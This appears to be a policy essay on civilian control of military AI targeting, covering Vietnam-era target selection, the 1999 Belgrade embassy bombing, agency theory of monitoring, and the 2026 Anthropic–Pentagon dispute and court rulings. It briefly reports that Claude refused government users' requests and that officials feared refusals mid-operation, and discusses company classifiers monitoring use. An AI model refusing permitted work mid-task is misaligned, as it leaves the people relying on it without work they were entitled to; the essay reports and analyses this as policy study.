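When civilian officials question and choose targets, officers' advice also becomes more important. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) discusses Golby's argument that encouraging officers to resign in protest would make civilians trust them less and so damage the advisory process. He would rather ask whether officers gave candid, expert advice before the decision. With a targeting system, that would include telling the secretary how often the system is wrong, even if the secretary has not asked.

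Presidents sometimes go against their commanders' advice. *The Right to Be Right* (Feaver, 2011) studies President George W. Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq, the "surge", which his key commanders recommended against. Deferring to them would have meant no surge, but Feaver thinks bluntly overruling them might have provoked a revolt of the generals and destroyed the plan's political support at home. In his view, Bush did better by combining some deference with some overruling. Feaver worked on Bush's National Security Council staff at the time, which gave him inside knowledge and also a reason to think well of the decision.

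The argument from elections is weaker for targeting, because elections alone will do little to correct officials' mistakes about targets. Barakat, the farm labourer who lost his arm in Barisha, could not vote in an American election, and neither could most of the people whom a mistaken strike is likely to kill. Voters may punish a president for losing a war but never hear about a strike on a vehicle on a Syrian road. This is hardly a reason to prefer officers, since Barakat could not dismiss the ground commander either.

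### Dahl's case against rule by experts

The political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether some subjects are so difficult that experts should rule. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he treated nuclear weapons as the most favourable case for "guardianship", Plato's idea of government by a small group with superior knowledge and virtue. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture given in Chile and adapted from the book, he argues that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the public good, and that no group of experts can be relied on to have all three.

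Dahl bases part of his discussion of moral understanding on the choice of nuclear targets. A planner can aim at military forces, command centres, industry or cities, but these overlap so much that the distinctions mean little. In a German war game in 1962, the planners chose only military targets, yet the theoretical death toll was between 10 and 15 million. Knowing how the weapons work does not help anyone decide whether such an attack could be justified, and Dahl suspects that specialising in them may dull a person's moral sense.

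Experts should do better than civilian officials on technical questions, but their knowledge is narrow, and many of their judgements rest on unproven assumptions about how the world works. In 1982 the warning centre of NORAD, the command that watches for a missile attack on North America, still lacked a reliable emergency power supply. Anyone who expected things to go wrong might have asked about it, even without technical training.

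Dahl also cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants imagine a disease that will kill 600 people. They choose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The expected number saved is 200 either way, and most people choose the certain option. If the researchers describe the same choices by the number who will die, most people choose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switch as readily as naive ones. The wording of a casualty estimate could similarly influence both the official who reads it and the officer who wrote it.

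This weakens the experts' claim to rule but doesn't show that elected officials would choose better. One of Dahl's own stories suggests they might not. From Johnson's presidency to Carter's, an official was responsible for the "Football", the briefcase containing the codes a US president needs to order a nuclear strike. That official wrote that no new president had received more than one briefing on its contents, and that no president could open it. Dahl uses the story to illustrate experts' carelessness, but the presidents had the authority to ask for a second briefing and apparently did not.

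Dahl was also arguing against guardians who hold power permanently and in their own right, which is far more than Huntington wanted for officers. A democracy can delegate decisions to experts and take them back. But Dahl concedes that citizens need some knowledge to delegate safely. In a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, he supposes that most citizens know too little even to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate. They would then have "alienated" their authority, or given it away, and would be living under guardians behind the outward forms of democracy. He thought this had already happened with nuclear weapons.

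According to Schaefer (1986), in *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl's remedy was better public information that everyone could understand. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren is less hopeful and concludes that no current idea of what nuclear strategy requires makes that strategy compatible enough with democracy.

Dahl was writing about citizens, but a secretary of defense can have the same problem. A secretary who approves a targeting system without knowing how often it mistakes a farm vehicle for a military one has not really set terms for its use. Still, delegating safely takes much less knowledge than running the system. The secretary needs to know roughly how it fails and how to withdraw permission when it does.

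Dahl also argued that the public should be allowed to make its own mistakes because people learn from them. This argument is weak for nuclear war but stronger for air strikes, because there are thousands of them. However, the public can learn only from errors that the government discloses.

### President Johnson's Tuesday lunches

Many American officers answer Cohen by citing Vietnam. The Ashbrook Center says it is an article of faith in the military that civilian meddling lost the war, and the usual example is President Johnson choosing bombing targets over lunch.

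Rolling Thunder, the air campaign against North Vietnam, ran from March 1965 to October 1968. *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* (Parks, 1982), a hostile but detailed account, describes how a target reached the president. Air force and navy commands in the region proposed it. Pacific Command reviewed it and passed it to the Joint Chiefs, who often removed targets they expected the White House to refuse. Next, the civilian staff of Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, reassessed each target separately and raised the military's estimates of noncombatant deaths and aircraft losses. The State Department then checked that a strike would not interfere with peace initiatives.

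The remaining targets went to the Tuesday lunch, where Johnson usually met the secretaries of state and defense, his national security adviser and his press secretary. By then, a single sheet of paper described each target's military value, the risk to American aircraft and pilots, the expected noncombatant deaths, and the danger to people from other countries. Everyone graded each target on those four points, someone averaged the grades, and Johnson used the averages to make his choice. An average can hide disagreement, because a target that everyone considers mediocre can get the same score as one that half the table considers essential and the other half disastrous.

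The White House also decided how pilots would attack, including the number of aircraft, the timing, the routes and the weapons. For the fuel depots at Hanoi and Haiphong in June 1966, it required clear weather, experienced crews and a single line of approach that avoided populated areas. For another package of targets, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* listed options for the president to tick. Johnson approved the two secretaries' recommendations and ticked an option to change "should" to "will". Bad weather then prevented strikes on six of the nine targets.

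Critics blame this system for several failures. The Joint Chiefs had proposed attacking 94 fixed targets in quick succession, and McNamara's general counsel found the targets lawful. Johnson instead increased the pressure gradually, using the bombing to send signals. Air Force Magazine (2015) describes the first target, Xom Bang, as "important enough but not too important". Parks argues that the slow pace gave North Vietnam time to disperse its supplies and build a dense air defence. Because Washington approved targets a week at a time, the defenders could place missiles along the routes they expected aircraft to take. The Joint Chiefs repeatedly asked to bomb Phuc Yen, the main base for North Vietnam's jets, but did not get permission until October 1967.

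Parks also accuses McNamara's staff of not understanding the targets they were grading. One proposed target was a factory that made 11,000 tyres a year for the 15,000 trucks on North Vietnam's supply routes. The staff pointed out that this was only 30 tyres a day, fewer than any American manufacturer produced. The comparison was irrelevant because North Vietnam had few other tyres.

Some of his other conclusions are less convincing. He says that if the White House had sought and followed advice on the law of war, the campaign would "undoubtedly" have ended in America's favour. But the law only sets the outer limit on what a president may bomb, and Johnson had political reasons to stay well inside it, such as wanting to keep the war from spreading beyond Vietnam. The lunches also controlled less of the bombing than their reputation suggests. Of 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1966, only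 about 1,000 were against fixed targets that the White House had authorised. On most of the others, crews searched for trucks and other traffic on the supply routes, though they had to stay out of large restricted zones around the main cities. One pilot complained to a senator about risking his life to bomb "an empty barracks or a bus".

Civilians also disagreed with one another. McNamara held that it made no difference where along the route American forces destroyed a rifle. Harold Brown, a physicist and the civilian secretary of the air force, told him this was wrong. Brown argued that in any flow, such as the diffusion of heat, interference near the source has a greater effect than the same interference near the end. He understood the problem better than McNamara did, and his argument supported the officers' case.

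Cohen accepts that Johnson and McNamara picked targets in North Vietnam, but he criticizes them for never questioning the assumptions behind "search and destroy", the army's method of fighting in the south, and for paying little attention to how the military organized its commands. They approved troops and equipment almost without limit and kept Westmoreland for four years, whereas Lincoln could conclude within months that a general was incapable. A review of *Supreme Command* quotes Cohen's view that misreading Vietnam and the Gulf War weakened civilian control and deepened mistrust between officers and politicians.

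His reply moves the argument from the air war, where Johnson controlled a lot, to the ground war, where he controlled little. It does not defend the grading of targets over lunch. It is stronger as a diagnosis of how Johnson dealt with his generals, because he made a great many choices about targets without hearing much argument about them. Parks supplies some of the best evidence for this. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, attended about three of the lunches each quarter. McNamara's staff changed military estimates without giving the Joint Chiefs a chance to respond, and the Chiefs held back requests that they thought hopeless.

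### How an embassy passed review

When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop its repression in Kosovo, Britain, France and other governments reviewed sensitive targets and could object to them. They usually objected because they feared noncombatant deaths or the reaction at home. General Wesley Clark, the American commander, negotiated with European governments as well as with Washington, and Cohen calls him a semi-independent actor. John Hamre, the US deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that the Pentagon would examine whether fighting in a coalition had made its military goals harder to reach.

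*Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999) also describes the American targeting procedure, which began, as it does now, with guidance from the president. Staff in the field and in Washington then assembled a folder on each target. The people who approved the target asked whether it was legitimate, what role it played in the enemy's operations, and whether attacking at another time of day or from another direction would reduce unintended damage, but they normally did not ask whether its location was correct.

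One of these folders was for the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. American intelligence officers had its street address in New Belgrade but not the coordinates a bomber needs. In CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the agency's director, George Tenet, testified that an officer looked for the address on three maps, none of which showed the building. He estimated its position with techniques that the military teaches for land navigation, which are too approximate for aiming bombs. The building he identified was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

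Analysts searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby. The databases still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away, although American officials had visited the new embassy. Satellite images showed no flag or other markings. Reviewers at European Command and the Joint Staff compared the coordinates with what a mapping analyst had already entered in the database, a check that Tenet called circular. The CIA reviewed the proposal in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building.

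One intelligence officer almost prevented the attack. The target had nothing to do with his job, but he remembered seeing years earlier that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples with his doubts. He then left for training and returned on 7 May to find the building on that night's list. By the time he reached Naples again, the aircraft was on its way, and officers there thought he meant that the building was a legitimate target even if it was not the headquarters. Nobody told the senior managers who might have stopped the strike, which killed three Chinese journalists.

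The officials who approved the target had asked sensible questions and received good answers, because the agency they meant to bomb did support the Yugoslav war effort. The guidance prohibited attacks on embassies, and Hamre said everybody knew this. Any of the officials would have seen that bombing the Chinese embassy would be a diplomatic disaster, but nothing in the folder suggested that the building was an embassy.

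The embassy bombing is only one case, and an unusual one. According to the Los Angeles Times article *CIA’s One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), the CIA picked no other target in the campaign, and Tenet admitted that it had no procedural guidelines for choosing targets. Hamre told Congress that the system for locating targets had worked 99.9 percent of the time, counting one failure in about 900 targets. His claim was somewhat premature, because the Pentagon knew of 30 cases of unintended damage and had not yet determined whether human error or mechanical failure had caused 14 of them.

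Vietnam gives some reason to think that the problem is general, since Johnson and his guests also worked from a summary. A president can learn from one page that a strike would endanger foreign ships in a harbour, and he is better placed than a colonel to judge the possible consequences, but he cannot tell from the page that a map is out of date. Other senior officials or allied governments will not notice the error either if they read the same page. AI-assisted targeting has the same weakness when the software draws on old records, and outdated information is one suspected cause of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

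Hamre proposed that each target folder include a description of how analysts had located the target, with stricter standards for an office block in a city than for an oil refinery. He believed that senior officers would have challenged the embassy's coordinates if they had known the method. CIA testimony made a similar point about telling reviewers how confident analysts were in a location, and on what evidence. A detection model's confidence score covers only part of this. The score may be high because the object looks like a military building, even if the record of who uses the building is years old.

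An official can ask how old a target's record is and who last checked it without knowing how to take a bearing or train a model. Churchill asked this kind of question about German fuel. Such questions take much longer than approving a summary. At the pace of the 2026 war with Iran, a secretary could have examined perhaps two or three targets a day this closely, ideally picked at random so that the staff could not prepare for them.

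## The view that AI moves control to officers and companies

A defense secretary who asks how analysts located a target needs someone who can explain it. Risa Brooks, the critic of Huntington's division of labour, predicted in *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* (War on the Rocks, 2018) that AI would make such explanations harder to get. The pessimistic view that real control will pass to officers and companies is based on this prediction.

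### A wider information gap

Officers already know more about military matters than the officials who supervise them. Brooks expects AI to widen this gap, because even the staff who use a system may struggle to explain why it produced a particular output. An official who gets a vague answer can't tell whether the officer doesn't know or would rather not say. Brooks thinks officials will have more reason to suspect officers of hiding behind the technology to get the policy they prefer. Some officials will presumably suspect honest officers too.

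Her example of AI advice is the 2016 match between Google's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, it made a move so strange that Lee left the room to think. A secretary who heard an equally strange recommendation from a general might discount it or consult a machine of his own. But while a game of Go has a result the same day, a secretary who refuses a target may never find out whether he was right, so he has few chances to learn when to trust the machine.

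Brooks also writes that political appointees will need technical training to oversee the military effectively, which is probably too strong. Someone without it could have asked how analysts had located the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But to judge harder questions, such as whether developers tested a model on images like the ones it now receives, an official needs either some training or a trained adviser with no stake in the answer.

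Brooks allows that officers may also lose influence. A carrier group's commander might one day tell an AI system to "protect the carrier", bypassing the subordinate officers who coordinate its defence today. As more expertise moves to technology firms, officers may also see their profession shrinking and campaign against the change. She compares this with General Matthew Ridgway's political campaign in the 1950s against President Eisenhower's nuclear strategy, which Ridgway feared would end the military's exclusive say over how to fight.

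### Advice that officials cannot afford to reject

Cohen's case for overruling generals is partly that military advice is opinion and that experienced officers have often been wrong. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, asks what happens when that advice is backed by better evidence, from software that searches past campaigns, war games and simulations for patterns and predicts which course of action is more likely to succeed. He expects the public to start believing such software if it consistently beats human judgement, even if it isn't perfect.

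In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the army chief of staff, told senators that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed this as "wildly off the mark". They could do so easily because Shinseki could cite only his experience. They were badly wrong, and both eventually lost their posts. Echevarria thinks a secretary would hesitate much longer before rejecting the same number from a respected model. He also suggests that analytics would have made General McChrystal's 2009 request for more troops in Afghanistan more persuasive.

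Officials would legally keep the final say, but they would have little to gain from contradicting the officers, whom the American public already trusts far more than its politicians. Echevarria calls the result de facto military supremacy.

Something similar could happen with a single target. Suppose that software predicts three noncombatant deaths and a secretary suspects that the number is too low. If he refuses the strike and the target escapes, there will be a record of him overruling the estimate. If he approves it and thirty people die, he can blame the estimate. Both possibilities encourage him to defer, and he would feel this pressure even if he understood the software well. (Whether people really do defer to such recommendations is a matter for experiments.)

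Echevarria also gives a reason to doubt his own forecast. Officials can buy rival analytics, and each side would then try to outdo the other and argue over whose analytics deserved more trust. The company with the best record would become what he calls the "Harvard of strategic analytics", and its opinion would be expensive. It would join Cohen's two-party dialogue as a third participant, and Echevarria doubts that it would reliably help the civilian side. It might not help officers much either, since he can imagine the military punishing commanders for ignoring the official analytics and dismissing others for not knowing when to ignore them.

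Echevarria admits that the article is speculative, and his evidence that the predictions would be good is thin. One example is West Point's football team, which follows its analytics on whether to risk a fourth-down play and succeeded 85.7 percent of the time in 2018 and 66.7 percent in 2019. A football team faces that choice repeatedly under fixed rules, whereas the United States decided only once how many troops to send to Iraq in 2003. Targeting is closer to football because a detection model produces thousands of outputs that someone could check. Checking them could build up the kind of record that makes advice hard to reject. Echevarria's argument may therefore fit targeting better than the grand strategy he wrote about, provided that someone does check what the missiles hit.

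### When monitoring stops paying

Peter Feaver's agency theory, from his book *Armed Servants* (2003), helps explain why a loss of visibility can change how officials behave. He borrows the idea from economists who study employers and employees. Civilian officials are the principals, who want a job done, and officers are the agents, who do it and know more about it. Officers "work" when they do what the officials want and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences, which can take a great deal of effort. Whether they shirk depends on how much their preferences differ from the officials', how likely the officials are to notice, and what punishment would follow. Officials choose how closely to watch, and watching takes time and staff and uses up goodwill. Feaver thinks incentives matter as well as the professional values that Huntington relied on to keep officers obedient.

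The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A secretary has ordered that two analysts check every detection before a strike, and a busy headquarters might be tempted to use one. Monitoring pays if

(chance of a harmful deviation) × (loss) × (chance of catching it) > cost of monitoring.

Suppose the chance of a deviation is 0.2, the loss from it is 100, and the chance that monitoring catches it is 0.8. The benefit of monitoring is 0.2 × 100 × 0.8 = 16. If monitoring costs 10, the net benefit to the secretary is 6. If the headquarters then adopts software so opaque that inspectors catch only half as many deviations, the chance of catching one falls to 0.4 and the benefit to 8. This is less than the cost, so a secretary who weighs only these numbers stops monitoring. The expected loss is then the full 20, even though the law hasn't changed and the officers are no less honest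 than before.

Good records could reverse this. With these numbers, monitoring breaks even when inspectors catch half of all deviations. If the software logs every detection, its score, who approved it and how long they looked, inspectors might catch 70 percent, which brings the benefit back up to 14. Searching the log automatically could also lower the cost of monitoring. At a cost of 6, monitoring would be worthwhile even if inspectors still caught only 40 percent. Testing would also help, because inspectors who have run the system on images with known answers know roughly how often a careful crew makes mistakes and can recognise an unusual error rate.

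The formula leaves out deterrence. Officers who expect an inspection are less likely to deviate, so the 0.2 probability of deviation may rise after the secretary stops monitoring. The formula also assumes that catching a deviation prevents the harm, but an inspector who reads a log the next morning can prevent only the next mistake. Finally, the size of the loss depends on the secretary's own judgment. If the victims live abroad and cannot vote, he may put it at 50, in which case even perfect detection would only break even.

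### Using companies' expertise and keeping control

Officials can promote an officer, dismiss him or send him before a court-martial. They have less power over an engineer at a private company, and that power depends largely on money and contract terms. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that governments cannot get the most out of such experts and fully control them at the same time. Companies produce better technology when they can work as they like, but the government then has less say over what they build and who uses it.

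Two pressures determine which side a government favours. Rapid technological change favours giving companies freedom, because officials cannot keep up with them. Competition with another great power favours control. Johansen and Kruck use these two pressures to explain four phases of American policy on autonomous weapons:

| Period | Technological change | Competition with China | Main approach |
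|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | moderate | moderate | develop the technology jointly with companies |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | strong | moderate | leave rules mostly to industry |
| mid to late 2010s | moderate | strong | build expertise inside government |
| early 2020s | strong | strong | binding rules, with sanctions |

Each approach left officials dissatisfied. In the second period the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a plan for networks of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Department of Defense struggled to oversee a contractor with more people and skills, and the programme was cancelled. Later the Department tried to develop its own expertise, opening a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, but companies were better at attracting talent. By 2023 industry was producing more than 70 percent of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that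 developers adapt to particular tasks.

Johansen and Kruck's dating of the periods is questionable. They call technological change moderate in the later 2010s, partly because AI patents had levelled off, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in those years. A theory with two causes and four outcomes can also fit four periods in one country fairly easily. The trade-off they describe is more convincing than the dating. It suggests that a government will depend heavily on the best companies and threaten them with penalties when technology changes fast and competition is intense, which is close to what happened to Anthropic.

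### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Department and was the first company to put one of the most advanced models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Their dispute began when the Department asked to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, without its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

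In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February 2026, the company's chief executive explained why he would not agree (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He considered today's models too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets alone, but thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said the Department had not accepted his offer to work with it on making them more reliable. He agreed that the Department was free to choose other contractors and promised to help it switch, but he objected to officials' threats to label the company a security risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it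 to remove its restrictions. He pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

The Department's argument was partly about reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

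The other part of the argument was about democracy. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, so Feaver's argument about the right to be wrong applies here too.

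Anthropic answered that it had never sought a say over operations. In a second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. The distinction is reasonable, since a supplier that declines to sell one kind of service isn't commanding troops. It becomes harder to maintain when an operation needs a service the supplier has excluded.

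The two sides also disagree about the facts. According to Fortune (2026), after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a January raid, a Palantir executive took an inquiry from Anthropic as disapproval of Claude's role and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or raising concerns with its partners beyond routine technical matters. Michael claimed on CNBC that the company's terms prohibited weapons development, but the conservative outlet RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had permitted it, along with offensive cyber operations.

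On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's removal from the government's supply chain, and Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. After that, contractors could no longer use the company's products in work for the Department. American forces kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Officials had the authority to exclude the company, but replacing its software during a war was harder.

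### What the courts have decided so far

Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, rejected the first designation. She found that the law behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract. She also ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

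A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The case concerns a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He saw no reason to doubt that the company's motives were noble, but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

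The majority pointed out that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved those problems, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and settled doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Their ruling therefore doesn't establish that the two restrictions made anyone less safe.

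The model's opacity helped the officials in this case by giving a secretary legal grounds to exclude its maker. Risa Brooks, by contrast, argues that a system nobody can explain weakens the official who oversees it. At the hearing, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Any large language model is somewhat unpredictable, so a future secretary could probably use the unpredictability argument against other suppliers.

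National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Lin's order against the first designation is permanent, while the second designation is still in force. The second designation covers work for the Department of Defense but not the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

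### OpenAI's contract and the president's memorandum

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on the day Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's removal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two prohibitions and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions, but the contract permits use for "all lawful purposes".

The wording reconciles them by tying most of the limits to existing rules. The Department may not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". An amendment of 2 March prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government has bought, which was the example Amodei gave. The Department thus accepted from one company a limit close to one it had refused from another a few days earlier.

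Anthropic wanted to set the limit on weapons itself. In OpenAI's contract, the limit depends on law and departmental policy, and the secretary can change the policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limit. The published wording gives a date for the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons only in the sentence about testing, and it is unclear how firmly the contract fixes the rule on human control.

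OpenAI puts more trust in its technical arrangements. Its models run only on cloud servers, and the company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It keeps full discretion over its safety software, and its staff with security clearances work alongside government staff. It also runs classifiers, programs that check whether users are crossing its limits, so OpenAI does some of the monitoring that agency theory assigns to officials.

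President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June that makes such arrangements harder to defend. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also covers testing and autonomous weapons, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that their personnel depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contract clauses or other means.

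A second clause requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to direct the termination of contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. The requirement extends to subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The exceptions allow for the trade-off that Johansen and Kruck describe, since an agency may need a company's model even when it objects to the company's conduct.

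The first clause has a sensible purpose, which is to keep a commander from losing a targeting system during a battle because a supplier has changed its mind. But the clause covers what a company is able to do, whatever it intends. OpenAI hosts the models, updates the classifiers and could end the contract if the government broke its terms. This arrangement seems to conflict with the clause unless agencies read it narrowly. Removing the company's ability to interfere would make the system more dependable, but it would also remove a monitor that might notice misuse officials had missed.

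### The argument for leaving it to Congress

Both sides of the Anthropic dispute have given reasons for Congress to set limits on military uses of AI. Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with AI, and Thayer wanted people accountable to voters to decide. A statute could satisfy both. If Congress prohibited a use, "all lawful purposes" would no longer include it, and no company would have to enforce the prohibition through its own terms.

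A statute would also apply more widely than a contract. Anthropic's restrictions applied only to Claude, so the Department could use another supplier or build its own model. A law would bind every supplier and the Department's own engineers, and would remain in force under the next secretary. Congress could also state whether a company that openly restricts its product is "manipulating" it, which would settle the question that divided the judges in Washington.

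Risa Brooks expects AI to make oversight harder for Congress as well as for Pentagon officials. The technology also changes so quickly that the president's memorandum requires the Department to review its autonomous weapons directive every year, and Congress rarely revises a law that often. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would be awkward to write into a statute because it depended on how reliable models were in early 2026. His objection to mass surveillance depends much less on the state of the technology and would be easier to legislate. While Congress does nothing, "all lawful purposes" leaves most of the choice to the executive.

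### Coercive power outside the armed forces

Rosa Brooks, a law professor who has worked at the Pentagon, doubts that officers have gained much power. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Brooks (2025) finds the evidence since 2001 mixed. The military has taken on many tasks that civilian agencies once did, but defence spending fell from 4.5 percent of national income in 2009 to 2.7 percent in 2024. President Biden overruled his senior officers on leaving Afghanistan. In his second term, President Trump has dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, among others. Brooks concludes that civilians are "most assuredly controlling the military".

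This is a problem for Echevarria's assumption that contradicting officers would hurt officials more than it helped them. A president who dismisses generals freely doesn't seem to feel that harm. Dismissals don't necessarily close the information gap, however, because a secretary can replace a general and still not know how often the targeting software is wrong. He may even find it harder to learn this if the next general is afraid to report bad news.

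Rosa Brooks argues that scholars of civil-military relations focus on the wrong institution, or at least on too few. The framers of the US Constitution feared the army because it had the means to coerce a whole population. Today, she argues, private groups and very powerful individuals can also coerce people on a large scale, using cyberattacks, AI, disinformation and the manipulation of financial markets. Civilians have also moved into military work. The CIA has played a large part in drone strikes, and contractors carry out missions that soldiers once did. The executive branch has often decided case by case who would lead an operation, and has used gaps in the reporting rules to avoid congressional oversight.

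Her argument only partly fits targeting. The armed forces still own the missiles, and a chain of command still approves strikes. But she is right that "civilian" is too loose a word here. An executive at Palantir or Anthropic is a civilian, so a company could shape every recommendation a commander receives without any soldier gaining power.

Officials sometimes ask company leaders for advice on military technology. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future military technology. Its co-leaders, under Emil Michael, are Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued, alleging that the project breaks a law that requires advisory committees to hold open meetings, make their records public and have a balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's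 Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records while the case continues. MITRE, the non-profit organisation running the study, has said that taking part will not give any company an advantage in government purchasing. The panel can only make recommendations, but they will concern what the armed forces should buy next, and at least two of its leaders have companies that sell to the armed forces.

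## The case for controlling AI targeting through rules set in advance

Civilian officials, unlike Musk and the other leaders of Project Meridian, decide what the armed forces may build and use. Supporters of control through rules think officials should put most of their effort into these decisions. A secretary of defense cannot review every strike, but he can decide months or years earlier which systems may exist, where commanders may use them, and what evidence developers must produce first.

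Setting rules in advance gives officials time to consult lawyers and engineers, and to require more tests from the developer. A written rule also applies to crews the secretary will never meet, and on days when he is distracted or does not understand the issue. But an error in the rule affects every strike made under it.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment".

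The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 white paper in which the government argued that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and every kind of war. Judgement also doesn't require manual control. A commander who decides how, when, where and why to launch a weapon may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody picks the individual target. The directive therefore permits weapons that select their own targets, although some news reports have claimed otherwise.

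Other clauses are more specific. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. If it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or get instructions from the operator. Operators need a display they can easily understand and a clear procedure for switching functions on and off.

The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it sets no maximum error rate. The glossary adds that reducing them does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. For the most autonomous weapons, three people decide what level is acceptable.

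Before formal development starts, the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. The same officials must approve it again before it enters operational use, except that the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the undersecretary for research and engineering. Each approval requires the signatures of two civilian officials and one military officer, and any of them can stop the weapon.

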